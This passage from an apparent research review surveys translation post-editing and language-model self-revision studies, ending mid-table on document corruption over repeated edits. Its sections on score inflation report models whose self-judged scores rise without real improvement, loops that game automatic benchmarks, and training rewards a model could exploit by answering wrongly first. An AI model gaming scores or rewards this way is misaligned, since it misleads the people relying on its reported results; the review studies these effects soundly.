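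Drafts improved more when the editor was of a different kind from the author. Gemini improved both human translations more than a single human edit did, while human editors improved all four machine drafts more than Gemini did. In German, Gemini cut major errors in the human translation by 27.8%, compared with 2.7% for the human editors. On GPT-4's draft, the human editors cut major errors by 4.3%, while Gemini increased them by 8.5%. This reversal is good evidence that neither editor was simply better. The pattern was much weaker in English, where Gemini's advantage on the human translation was only 0.09 points and a second human edit matched it.

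Every kind of edit improved some segments and made others worse. After one human edit of the German human translation, the share of bad paragraphs (those scoring 5 or more) fell only from 29.1% to 27.8%, because new bad paragraphs partly replaced those the editors had repaired. Some of these changes may come from raters judging similar text inconsistently. The human editors did much better on GPT-4's draft, raising the share of paragraphs with no errors from 33.5% to 45.7%.

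### Why editors miss errors in familiar text

Human editors changed 35% of the paragraphs in the German human translation and 68% of those in GPT-4's draft, although GPT-4's draft had the better score. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook faults in human translations because the patterns are familiar, and that errors stand out in machine text because its patterns are less familiar.

Gemini's edits only partly fit this idea. It reworded the German human translation more heavily than it did GPT-4's draft, but it changed a larger share of GPT-4's paragraphs (61% against 51%). If familiarity explains why Gemini improved GPT-4's draft so little, it must extend across companies, since Google built Gemini and OpenAI built GPT-4.

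An experiment by Daems and Macken counts against another possible explanation, that editors check machines' work harder because they distrust machines. Li and Daems (2025) describe the experiment in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality*. Professional translators corrected human and machine translations, and the researchers misled some of them about which kind they had. The translators changed machine text most, and improved it most, when they thought a person had written it. A company that labels its drafts as machine-made may therefore get less careful editing, perhaps because translators consider post-editing a quicker job.

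### Changes of taste

Editors also replace correct phrases with ones they prefer. These changes fix no errors, so they can only lower the keep rate, although they may improve the style.

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, counted these changes word by word. Five translation students corrected a Finnish machine translation of a short English text, with instructions to keep as much of the draft as possible. They made 679 edits, of which 11 mixed necessary and unnecessary changes. The rest divide as follows:

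| | Result correct | Result incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit was necessary | 377 | 20 |
| Edit was unnecessary | 235 | 36 |

The students also missed 36 necessary corrections. About 13% of the unnecessary edits turned a correct word into an error.

These counts are enough to estimate both rates. Leaving out the mixed edits, about 75% of the words in the draft were correct. The students preserved 97.2% of the correct words and fixed 87% of the wrong ones, which raised accuracy to about 95%. At these rates, they would make a draft worse if more than about 97% of its words were already correct. The draft came from 2016 machine translation systems, which left plenty to correct, and the students would probably fix a smaller share of the subtler errors in a modern draft.

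Experience doesn't seem to stop translators from making unnecessary changes. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, found that experienced translators tended to make redundant edits to machine output. *Translation Revision and Post-editing* describes a study by de Almeida in which 20 people post-edited a 1,008-word text and made an average of 45 changes of preference each, or one every 22 words. Koponen and Salmi report that the editors in the same study introduced new errors in about 5% of the cases analysed and missed essential changes in 11% to 15%.

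A second editor has fewer errors left to correct, so a larger share of their changes is probably a matter of taste. Li and Daems cite a study of a literary translation that one person post-edited and another then revised. The post-editor mostly corrected the machine's errors, while the reviser mostly made optional changes, such as adding linking words, adjusting the style and spelling out what the text had left implicit.

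Some second edits make a translation worse. Mossop (2007), in *Empirical studies of revision*, describes an experiment by Künzli in which ten professional translators revised a German translation of a French legal text. Four of the ten made it worse. Only three made more justified changes than unnecessary changes, new errors and omissions combined. Several made unnecessary changes even while saying aloud that they should avoid them. Fatigue probably contributed, because the translators who revised the legal text first improved it, while those who reached it after two other texts made it worse. One of the better revisers went back over his changes and asked himself whether each was necessary.

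However, counting unnecessary edits alone is a poor way to identify a bad reviser. Mossop also reports figures from Peter Arthern, who ran an English translation service for the Council of the European Communities and examined 200 decisions by each of twelve revisers. The best reviser made 18 unnecessary changes, twice as many as the worst, but missed or introduced only 3 errors, compared with the worst reviser's 108.

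Li and Daems use a score that counts both sides. They add up the errors that a reviser corrected, subtract the ones the reviser introduced, and divide by the number of errors in the draft, with serious errors counting double. If all errors count equally, the score in terms of the keep rate $k$, the fix rate $f$ and the draft's accuracy $a$ is

$$f - (1-k)\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The score is zero exactly at the break-even point of the simple model, so someone who does well on poor drafts may score below zero on good ones.

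Checking a translation against the original text makes a large difference. In an experiment by Brunette and colleagues, also covered in Mossop's review, professionals revised French translations under two conditions, using the English source in one and working mainly from the French in the other. Without the source, they corrected 81 errors and introduced 89. With it, they introduced 113 but missed 163 fewer. If the translations needed the same corrections both times, the revisers corrected about 244 errors with the source, three times as many. The versions checked against the source were also more readable.

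### Models that rewrite good translations

Recent models still tend to change too much. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic correction systems in a 2025 competition could improve translations but had difficulty making only small edits, even when given information about likely errors.

For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed good translations of 3,277 documents as a standard for judging other systems. Software chose the most promising of up to 26 machine translations for each document, and GPT-5.5 then corrected it. With two early prompts, GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 99% of the documents. With a stricter prompt for minimal edits, it still changed more than 98%. The average score on MetricX, an automatic estimate of translation errors, worsened from 4.07 to 4.52.

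Part of that decline is misleading. The software had chosen 154 documents that seemed to be in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, and MetricX had rated some of them highly. GPT-5.5 repaired nearly all of these, which worsened its score. Kanojia and colleagues also found that MetricX agreed with human judgments of translation pairs only 58% of the time. So the score is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 made the documents worse, but the extent of the rewriting is clear.

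In response, the researchers limited which edits they used. Among documents in the right language, they considered a GPT-5.5 edit only if the chosen translation was in the worst 5% for its language pair, and they accepted the edit only if its MetricX score was at least as good as the unedited translation's. They used edited versions of only 29 documents. Cohere's developers apply a similar rule when training a translation model. *North Small Translate* (2026) explains that they keep training examples of post-editing only when a language model scores the edited version above the draft.

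Whether a model improves a good human translation depends heavily on the model. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, had six open models edit human translations of English texts into 54 languages. They ran some models both with and without explicit reasoning, making ten set-ups. The human drafts had an average MetricX score of 3.02, where lower is better. Gemma 4 31B lowered the score to 2.90 without reasoning and 2.76 with it. The other eight set-ups raised it, to 5.73 in the worst case.

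Gemma's own translations of the same texts scored 3.58 and 3.32, worse than the human drafts it improved. This supports the idea that an editor can help by noticing different things from the author, even without being the better translator. MetricX scored each version against a human correction of the same human draft, which favours versions that stay close to that draft. This bias may exaggerate the harm the weaker models did, but it makes Gemma's gain more convincing.

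### What repeated refinement improves

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine language models translate literary texts in seven language pairs and then revise their own translations four times. An AI judge scored each version on an MQM-style scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Tan and colleagues recommend having a model translate a long passage at once and then revise it sentence by sentence. With this method, GPT-5.2 was 1.3, 2.3, 1.8 and 2.0 points above its starting score of 90.0 after successive rounds, and DeepSeek-V3 was 1.6, 4.0, 4.1 and 3.6 points above its starting score of 85.7. Most of the models had made nearly all their progress by the second round.

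Professional raters then assessed more than a million words of translations from four models. The table shows how the translations' scores changed after a simple request for a better translation.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +7.8 |
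| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +5.6 |

The overall score is calculated separately and is not the sum of the other columns. Refinement made every model's translations read better, but accuracy rose only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first drafts were the least accurate. The declines for the other three are small and could be due to chance. When translators compared DeepSeek's first drafts with its fourth revisions, they preferred the revision for fluency in 76.5% of cases and the draft in 2%. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50% of cases and the draft in 16%, but nearly all of that advantage came from Spanish. In German, they preferred the revision in 14 of the 27 comparisons that weren't ties.

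Tan and colleagues argue that the models mostly rewrite a text into the kind of language they are most likely to produce, rather than finding and fixing errors. On average, DeepSeek changed 21% of the words in its drafts, and the words it had been least confident about when translating were no more likely to change than the rest. When it revised without seeing the original text, the AI judge's score rose by 2.0 points for fluency and fell by 3.8 for accuracy. Like Brunette's human revisers, an editor who sees only the translation can make it read smoothly while moving it further from the original.

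Scores changed considerably when a strong model, DeepSeek, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B, edited each other's drafts. Qwen lowered DeepSeek's draft from 85.7 to 75.9 in one pass. DeepSeek raised Qwen's draft from 64.8 to 83.1 in one pass and 88.3 after three, close to the 89.8 it reached from its own draft. This fits the simple model, in which repeated passes lead to the reviewer's ceiling from any starting point. Qwen's results fit less well, because after three passes DeepSeek's draft was still at 75.5, while Qwen's own draft had reached only 66.1. Apparently Qwen left some of DeepSeek's good choices alone every time, so the starting point still mattered.

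Further rounds may also start to make translations worse. Marmonier and colleagues asked models to translate each text two to five times, improving on the previous version each time. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning, had an average MetricX error score of 3.50 on its first version, 3.35 on its second and 4.10 on its fifth. But the models chose when to stop, so the later averages cover fewer and possibly harder texts, which may explain some of the rise.

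### Whether people still improve the best machine drafts

Human translations no longer outscore the best machine translations in these comparisons. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at competitions in which raters scored a professional human translation alongside the machine entries. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the best machine entry beat it in all three pairs tested. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of the human translation's segments contained at least one error, depending on the languages. WMT (2026), the conference behind these competitions, planned to use only corrected or automatically selected machine output as reference translations in its 2026 task for software that scores translations.

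People may still be able to improve a machine's draft. Gemma improved human drafts that were better than its own, and a person might do the same for a model's drafts. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, a 2026 study of specialised texts, found that human raters saw significant improvements after people edited the output of three translation systems, while automatic scores hardly changed. In the same study, experts in language technology improved the drafts more than translators did, so knowledge of the subject may matter more than training in translation. But the systems included Systran and eTranslation, which are dedicated translation services, so the result may not apply to the strongest general models.

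There is still little direct evidence about people editing those models' translations. When the models refine their own translations, they improve fluency much more reliably than accuracy, so a human editor can probably add most by checking the meaning against the original. This also matters when deciding who should edit last. An editor who mainly polishes the wording would be repeating what the model already does well, at the risk of adding new errors.

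## Language models revising their own answers

Self-revision, such as a language model refining its own translation, is the easiest review layer to add because it needs no second model, tools or people. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it works, partly because they tested it on different tasks.

### The draft, critique and revise loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a loop that many later studies adapted:

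1. The model reads the task and writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the task and the draft, and writes a criticism.
3. It reads the task, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new version.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a set number of rounds or the criticism finds nothing left to change.

In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The criticism was that this was slow and a formula would be better, and the next version calculated N(N+1)/2 directly. Specific criticism like this made a large difference on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none.

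The loop is based on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, identify as the hypothesis behind this research. Madaan and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis on some tasks but not others. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that contained 20 to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%, and judges preferred its revised conversational replies to the originals by 74.6% to 25.4%. But its score on school arithmetic only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own arithmetic answers, it found nothing wrong with 94% of them, although about a quarter were wrong.

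Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-revision usually made reasoning worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | First answer | After 1 revision | After 2 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
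| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2, arithmetic | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2, common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions in each set, so GPT-4's small drops in accuracy on the common-sense questions could be due to chance. Llama 2's drops are far too large to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported better results. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which raised GPT-3.5's score on the common sense questions from 75.8% to 89.7% instead of letting it fall sharply. Others had compared a process that generates many answers with one that generates a single answer. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated arithmetic problems for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, got 83.0% right, while a vote among nine independent answers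 got 88.2%.

The last problem was a weak first prompt. In Madaan and colleagues' sentence-writing task, the model received clearer instructions for revising than for writing its draft. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

### People and models under the same conditions

None of this showed whether self-revision is also hard for people or only for language models. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues had people and models do the same tasks in two passes, with the same prompts. Each person or model first answered a question, then saw it again with either their own earlier answer or someone else's, which they could keep or change. They received no other information.

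In one task, participants read 908 film reviews and guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. In another, they saw a chosen answer, which might be wrong, to each of 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to pick the explanation that led to it. In the third, they answered, in their own words, 250 questions about the order and timing of events. The people were crowdworkers in India without special expertise, usually four or five per question.

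The table shows first-pass and second-pass results. The film ratings column gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics explanations | Questions about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
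| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

Every model's film ratings got worse, by between 5% and 29%, while people's error fell by 18%. On the mathematics task the models barely moved and people gained five points. People had more room to improve on films, since their first ratings were worse than any model's. But the three best people started at 1.60, about level with Claude, and still improved to 1.21. (Picking people by their results flatters them somewhat.)

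To separate the effect of revision from luck, Tao and colleagues ran every model ten more times under two conditions. On the second pass, the model either saw its first answer or answered again from scratch. Seeing the first answer made all five models significantly worse at rating films. On the mathematics task, it made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's accuracy by two points. On the questions about time, Claude got 54.8% right when it saw its first answer and 53.0% when it started from scratch (p = 0.002), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that revision never helped significantly. However, this gain is small and comes from only 250 questions, and the test accounts for randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

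Part of the damage came from the wording of the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked whether the participant agreed or disagreed, and added that agreement was not required. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less and the harm shrank but did not disappear. People improved under the original wording, so they were at least less swayed by it.

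#### Who improves whose answers

Tao and colleagues also had every participant revise everyone else's answers. For each task, they arranged the results in a matrix with a row for each reviser and a column for each source of first answers. Each cell gives the share of answers that the reviser improved minus the share made worse.

People's revisions rarely made answers worse, even when they revised film ratings from models that had been more accurate than the people revising them. The models nearly always made one another's film ratings worse but mostly improved people's ratings, which had started out less accurate. On the mathematics task, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest model, improved most of the others' answers.

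The researchers conclude that a model pulls any answer towards the one it would normally give. This improves answers that are worse than its usual one and harms those that are better, much as repeated passes in the simple model approach the reviewer's ceiling from either side. People, however, improved answers that were better than their own, perhaps because they changed only ratings that looked clearly wrong. They revised less often than the models did, and a larger share of their changes helped.

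Another test separated finding an error from fixing it. On the mathematics task, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% of its wrong answers, Claude 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral and Llama 17%. Guessing among the other three choices would fix 33%, so the two weakest models did worse than guessing even when told they were wrong. The hint helped them mainly by stopping them from changing right answers.

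#### More passes and newer models

Nearly all the change came on the first revision when Tao and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise answers to the mathematics task up to five times. Each model worked from its own previous answer, from two of its own independent answers, or from the other model's answer. The only clear gain occurred when GPT-4o saw an answer from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and later revisions did not add to it, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

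Two newer models followed the same pattern on that task. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Given the variation between runs, GPT-5-mini's drop could easily be chance, but GPT-5.2's probably isn't.

### Whether a second pass can add anything

Tao and colleagues explain these results with information theory. A model derives its first answer from the question, so the answer adds no new information about the truth. They argue that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer without outside evidence.

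The premise is sound. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the question and $A$ the model's first answer. For a given model, $A$ depends only on $X$ and chance, so

$$I(Y;A\mid X)=0.$$

This means someone who had already worked out everything $X$ implies about $Y$ would learn nothing more from $A$. But no model works out everything a question implies. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so in this technical sense there is no uncertainty to reduce even before the first attempt. The model needs more computation, which a second pass can supply.

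Suppose a model is asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, and it answers 79 and 101. Multiplying them gives 7,979, so the model can reject its answer on a second pass without any new information, and may then find the correct pair, 83 and 97.

The experiment also counts against the argument, because people received no new information between passes and still improved on all three tasks. A lack of new information therefore can't explain why the models did differently. The argument is stronger for film ratings, because the text of a review doesn't fully determine the rating its author chose. Even a perfect reader would sometimes be wrong, and rereading wouldn't help. That would explain why ratings stop improving, but it wouldn't explain why they get worse.

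The paper's measure of "information gain" needs some care too. Its formal definition is a mutual information, a quantity that can never be negative, yet the paper reports negative values. What the researchers actually calculate is a change in cross-entropy. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's chances of giving the right answer before and after revision, the change is

$$\log_2\frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

A model that answers correctly in eight of ten runs before revision and six of ten afterwards scores $\log_2(0.6/0.8)$, or about −0.42 bits. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, this score is the fall in accuracy expressed on a logarithmic scale. It adds no evidence beyond the accuracy figures and does not measure information that the revision destroyed.

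If extra computation is what matters, self-revision should help most where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested this with satisfiability puzzles, which ask for a set of true and false values that meets a long list of conditions. Finding one can take a lot of trial and error, but checking one only means going through the list. All five models in their study improved:

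| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

The models very rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept about 99% of its right answers and fixed about 58% of its wrong ones. Stav and colleagues also asked two other models to rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each of about 23 kinds of reasoning problem. Revision helped more on the kinds rated easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

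Revision used at least twice the computation of a first answer, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. A model that wrote two independent answers and kept whichever met the conditions might have done as well.

Results on other tasks vary widely. Zhang compared first and revised answers from 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about short texts, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some of the gains may overstate the benefit of revision. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on arithmetic, but 17.4% is unusually low for that model, and its first answers may have been in the wrong format. The wording of the prompt also affected results. Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on the yes/no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts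 that encouraged switching answers more strongly lowered it more.

### Editing that fades out

Researchers can test whether a model ever stops editing a text, even though polishing has no single right answer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. They told it to preserve every claim and number and to leave good sentences alone. They measured each change as the number of single-character edits between two versions, divided by the length of the longer one.

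With random variation turned down as far as possible, the first round changed 5.9% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. GPT-5.5 began returning abstracts unchanged after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default setting, edits shrank more slowly and never quite stopped, and 44% of abstracts still changed in the last round. The average change there closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}+0.0070,$$

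where $t$ is 0 for the first round. Apart from the constant at the end, each round's edits were about 40% as large as those of the round before. By the fourth round, they came to about 1% of the text.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts, and preferred the tenth every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 for the originals to 4.1 for the first versions and 5.0 for the tenth, while its average for technical accuracy was 5.0 throughout. This is some evidence that the later rounds did no harm, but the perfect averages suggest that the judge was undemanding. No person assessed the abstracts, and model judges can miss changes of content. A stable text isn't necessarily correct either, since GPT-5.5 could return an abstract unchanged while it still contained a false claim.

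Models also stop revising too early when they choose when to stop. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. A separate model checked each answer against a list of about ten criteria. Most models stopped revising after three or four turns on average, although even the best had met all the criteria on fewer than a third of the problems. Over five turns, that share rose from 27.5% to 29.1% for GPT-5 and from 29.5% to 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

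Those models could often fix a fault once they were told what to look for. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria without saying which it had failed, its score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one revision. When they told Claude Opus 4.1 which criteria it had missed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4% over five turns. But the researchers built many of the lists of criteria from model answers, so a criterion could reveal part of the solution. A model given the criteria at the outset might also have written a much better first draft.

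### Revising against written criteria

*GIER* (Dewri, 2025) tested a middle course, in which the prompt describes possible weaknesses, such as leaving out relevant evidence, but does not identify the specific faults in the model's answer. The model scores its answer from 0 to 10 on each weakness, explains the scores and revises. Dewri ran five rounds on 100 examples from each of three tasks.

One task was to find the evidence in a scientific abstract that supports or refutes a claim. Another was to select the sentences of a privacy policy that answer a question. Recall is the share of the right material that the model found, and precision is the share of its selections that were right. These are GPT-4.1's results:

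| | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence, recall | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Privacy policies, recall | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Privacy policies, precision | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. On privacy policies, the model found more of the right sentences by selecting more sentences of every kind, so precision fell from the first round onwards. The harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of right sentences found) rose from about 0.54 to 0.58 after three rounds and 0.59 after five. GPT-4.1 also tried to answer more of the 50 questions that the policies did not answer, attempting 21 at first and 33 after one revision.

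The criteria largely determined how revision changed the answers. When Dewri removed the criterion for complete coverage, final precision on privacy policies rose by 36% and recall fell by 49%. A company that writes such criteria is therefore choosing between more false positives and more omissions, even if it doesn't realise it.

Adding the criteria to the first prompt achieved much of the benefit without a revision loop. It raised recall of scientific evidence from 0.63 to 0.74. In the third task, where the model explained whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the share of human reasoning steps that the model reproduced from 0.62 to 0.75. After five rounds of revision, that share was 0.71. As in Huang and colleagues' sentence-writing experiment, better initial instructions produced part of the improvement that a researcher might have credited to revision.

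### Scores that rise without better work

A model that judges its own drafts can report progress that readers don't see. Suppose the judge's score for a version is

$$S = Q + B,$$

where $Q$ is the quality a careful reader would find and $B$ is the judge's error. The loop only sees $S$. If a revision raises the score from 6 to 8 while quality goes from 6 to 6.5, three-quarters of the apparent gain is error. When one model both writes and judges, the same misunderstanding can shape the text and its score.

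Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested self-revision on 23 college application essays. For five rounds, GPT-3.5 scored each essay and then rewrote it. Three people also graded each version on the same scale, without seeing the other versions. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores for its later versions were still rising.

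Something about the shared conversation seems to have inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because the judge had just asked for changes and could see that the author had made them. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same blind spots because they are the same model, but this result makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the model's scores and people's was no longer significant, though with only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller gap could have gone unnoticed. Scoring the final version in a fresh session is an easy precaution.

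*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports similar inflation across six model families and three tasks, including translation. Revision made the text more fluent but did not necessarily improve the translation or add more of the required concepts. Larger models were less biased, and outside feedback reduced the bias considerably.

Some models grade their own work more harshly than other models do. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions that their source documents can't support, compares the grades models gave their own answers with the grades other models gave those answers. On one dataset, Nova Pro passed its own answers 43 percentage points more often than other models passed them, and GPT-4o 20 points more often. Claude 4 Sonnet passed its own answers 26 points less often. Some of these gaps may exist only because a judge is lenient or strict with every model.

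Incompetence also explains some apparent favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may write a wrong answer and then approve it, but it might approve the same mistake from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each model's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on those of similarly capable models. The correction reduced measured self-preference by almost 99% on a set of mathematics problems. Models in the Qwen2.5 family still favoured themselves. In a revision loop, the mistake survives whether the cause is favouritism or incompetence. Bringing in another model can help with favouritism, but not with a problem that neither model can solve.

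Models' favouritism towards their own drafts seems to matter less when a machine can verify the correction. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models were at most slightly more reluctant than a fresh model to accept a verified fix to their own drafts. But a loop that optimises an automatic score can still raise the score without improving the work. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8% of attempts to speed up one set of programs improved the score but not the real task.

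Keeping the best-scoring version adds the same selection bias seen in the AI-revised conference papers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds that loops that revise the instructions for a task routinely overstate their progress. Checking the result on a small set of examples the loop had never used removed this bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

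### Training and newer models

Most of these experiments used models as their developers released them and changed only the prompt. Zhang cites work by Kumar and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues that used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results during training, to teach models to check and correct their own answers. The reward is hard to design. If it depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it by getting the first answer right and copying it, which teaches nothing about correction. If it includes a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the model can earn more by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. A sensible reward has to count the quality of the first answer as well as the improvement.

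Developers have also trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering, which often includes checking intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of the same Qwen3 model. Over five turns, the reasoning version improved from 16.0% to 17.4%, while the ordinary version fell from 20.9% to 19.3%. Reasoning training was therefore associated with better self-revision, although the ordinary version still scored higher at the end.

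DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did less of such checking as it revised. Its reasoning became 70% shorter after the first turn, and by the third turn the model was mostly confirming that its answer was consistent instead of trying other approaches. Its keep rate, measured on individual criteria, fell from about 94% on the first revision to 57% on the second. A forecast that assumed constant rates would not have predicted this drop.

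Newer models have less to gain on the easier tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved in all of Stav and colleagues' comparisons, but its accuracy rose by only one to three points because its first answers were already good. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards the first answer. The benefit also depends on the field. In *RefineBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems but little in mathematics, while GPT-5 did well in mathematics and poorly in law. None of these studies tested a GPT-6 model, so the rates for the strongest systems of late 2026 could be quite different.

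Training a small program to select which answers a model should revise takes less computation than retraining the model. Zhang did this using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On the yes/no questions, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. But the selector could also miss answers that revision would have corrected. On questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the selector left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records don't show that the selectors were always tuned and tested on separate questions. Anyone using a selector would need to compare it with never revising and always revising on their own work.

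## Damage that accumulates over long chains of edits

A revision can also damage parts of a text that nobody asked the model to change. A language model often writes out the whole document again to correct one sentence, whereas a person using a word processor leaves the rest of the file alone. On every pass, the model therefore has to copy each unchanged sentence, number and heading correctly.

In the simple model, the untouched parts go through a layer with a fix rate of zero. The share that is right after $t$ passes is then

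$$a(t) = k^t\,a(0),$$

which falls towards zero unless the keep rate is exactly 1. Suppose a model copies each of the 500 entries in a ledger correctly with a probability of 99.99%. After one pass there is a 95% chance that the whole ledger is still right, and after 20 passes only a 37% chance. About 99.8% of the entries would still be right by then, so the damage would be slight and very easy to overlook.

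*LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for editing long documents, argues that giving a model the full text for every edit can also distract it from the relevant passages and lead to incorrect edits.

### Edits that should cancel out

Damage over many edits is hard to measure because someone would normally have to check every version. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by using pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts.

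The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. It has 310 sets of real documents, mostly between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Each set comes with several pairs of edits, plus 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model doesn't need. The main experiment put 19 language models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, with nobody checking the work in between.

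The researchers wrote a program for each domain that compares the final document with the original and scores it from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

The table gives average scores for some of the models. The last column shows what the score would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

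| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
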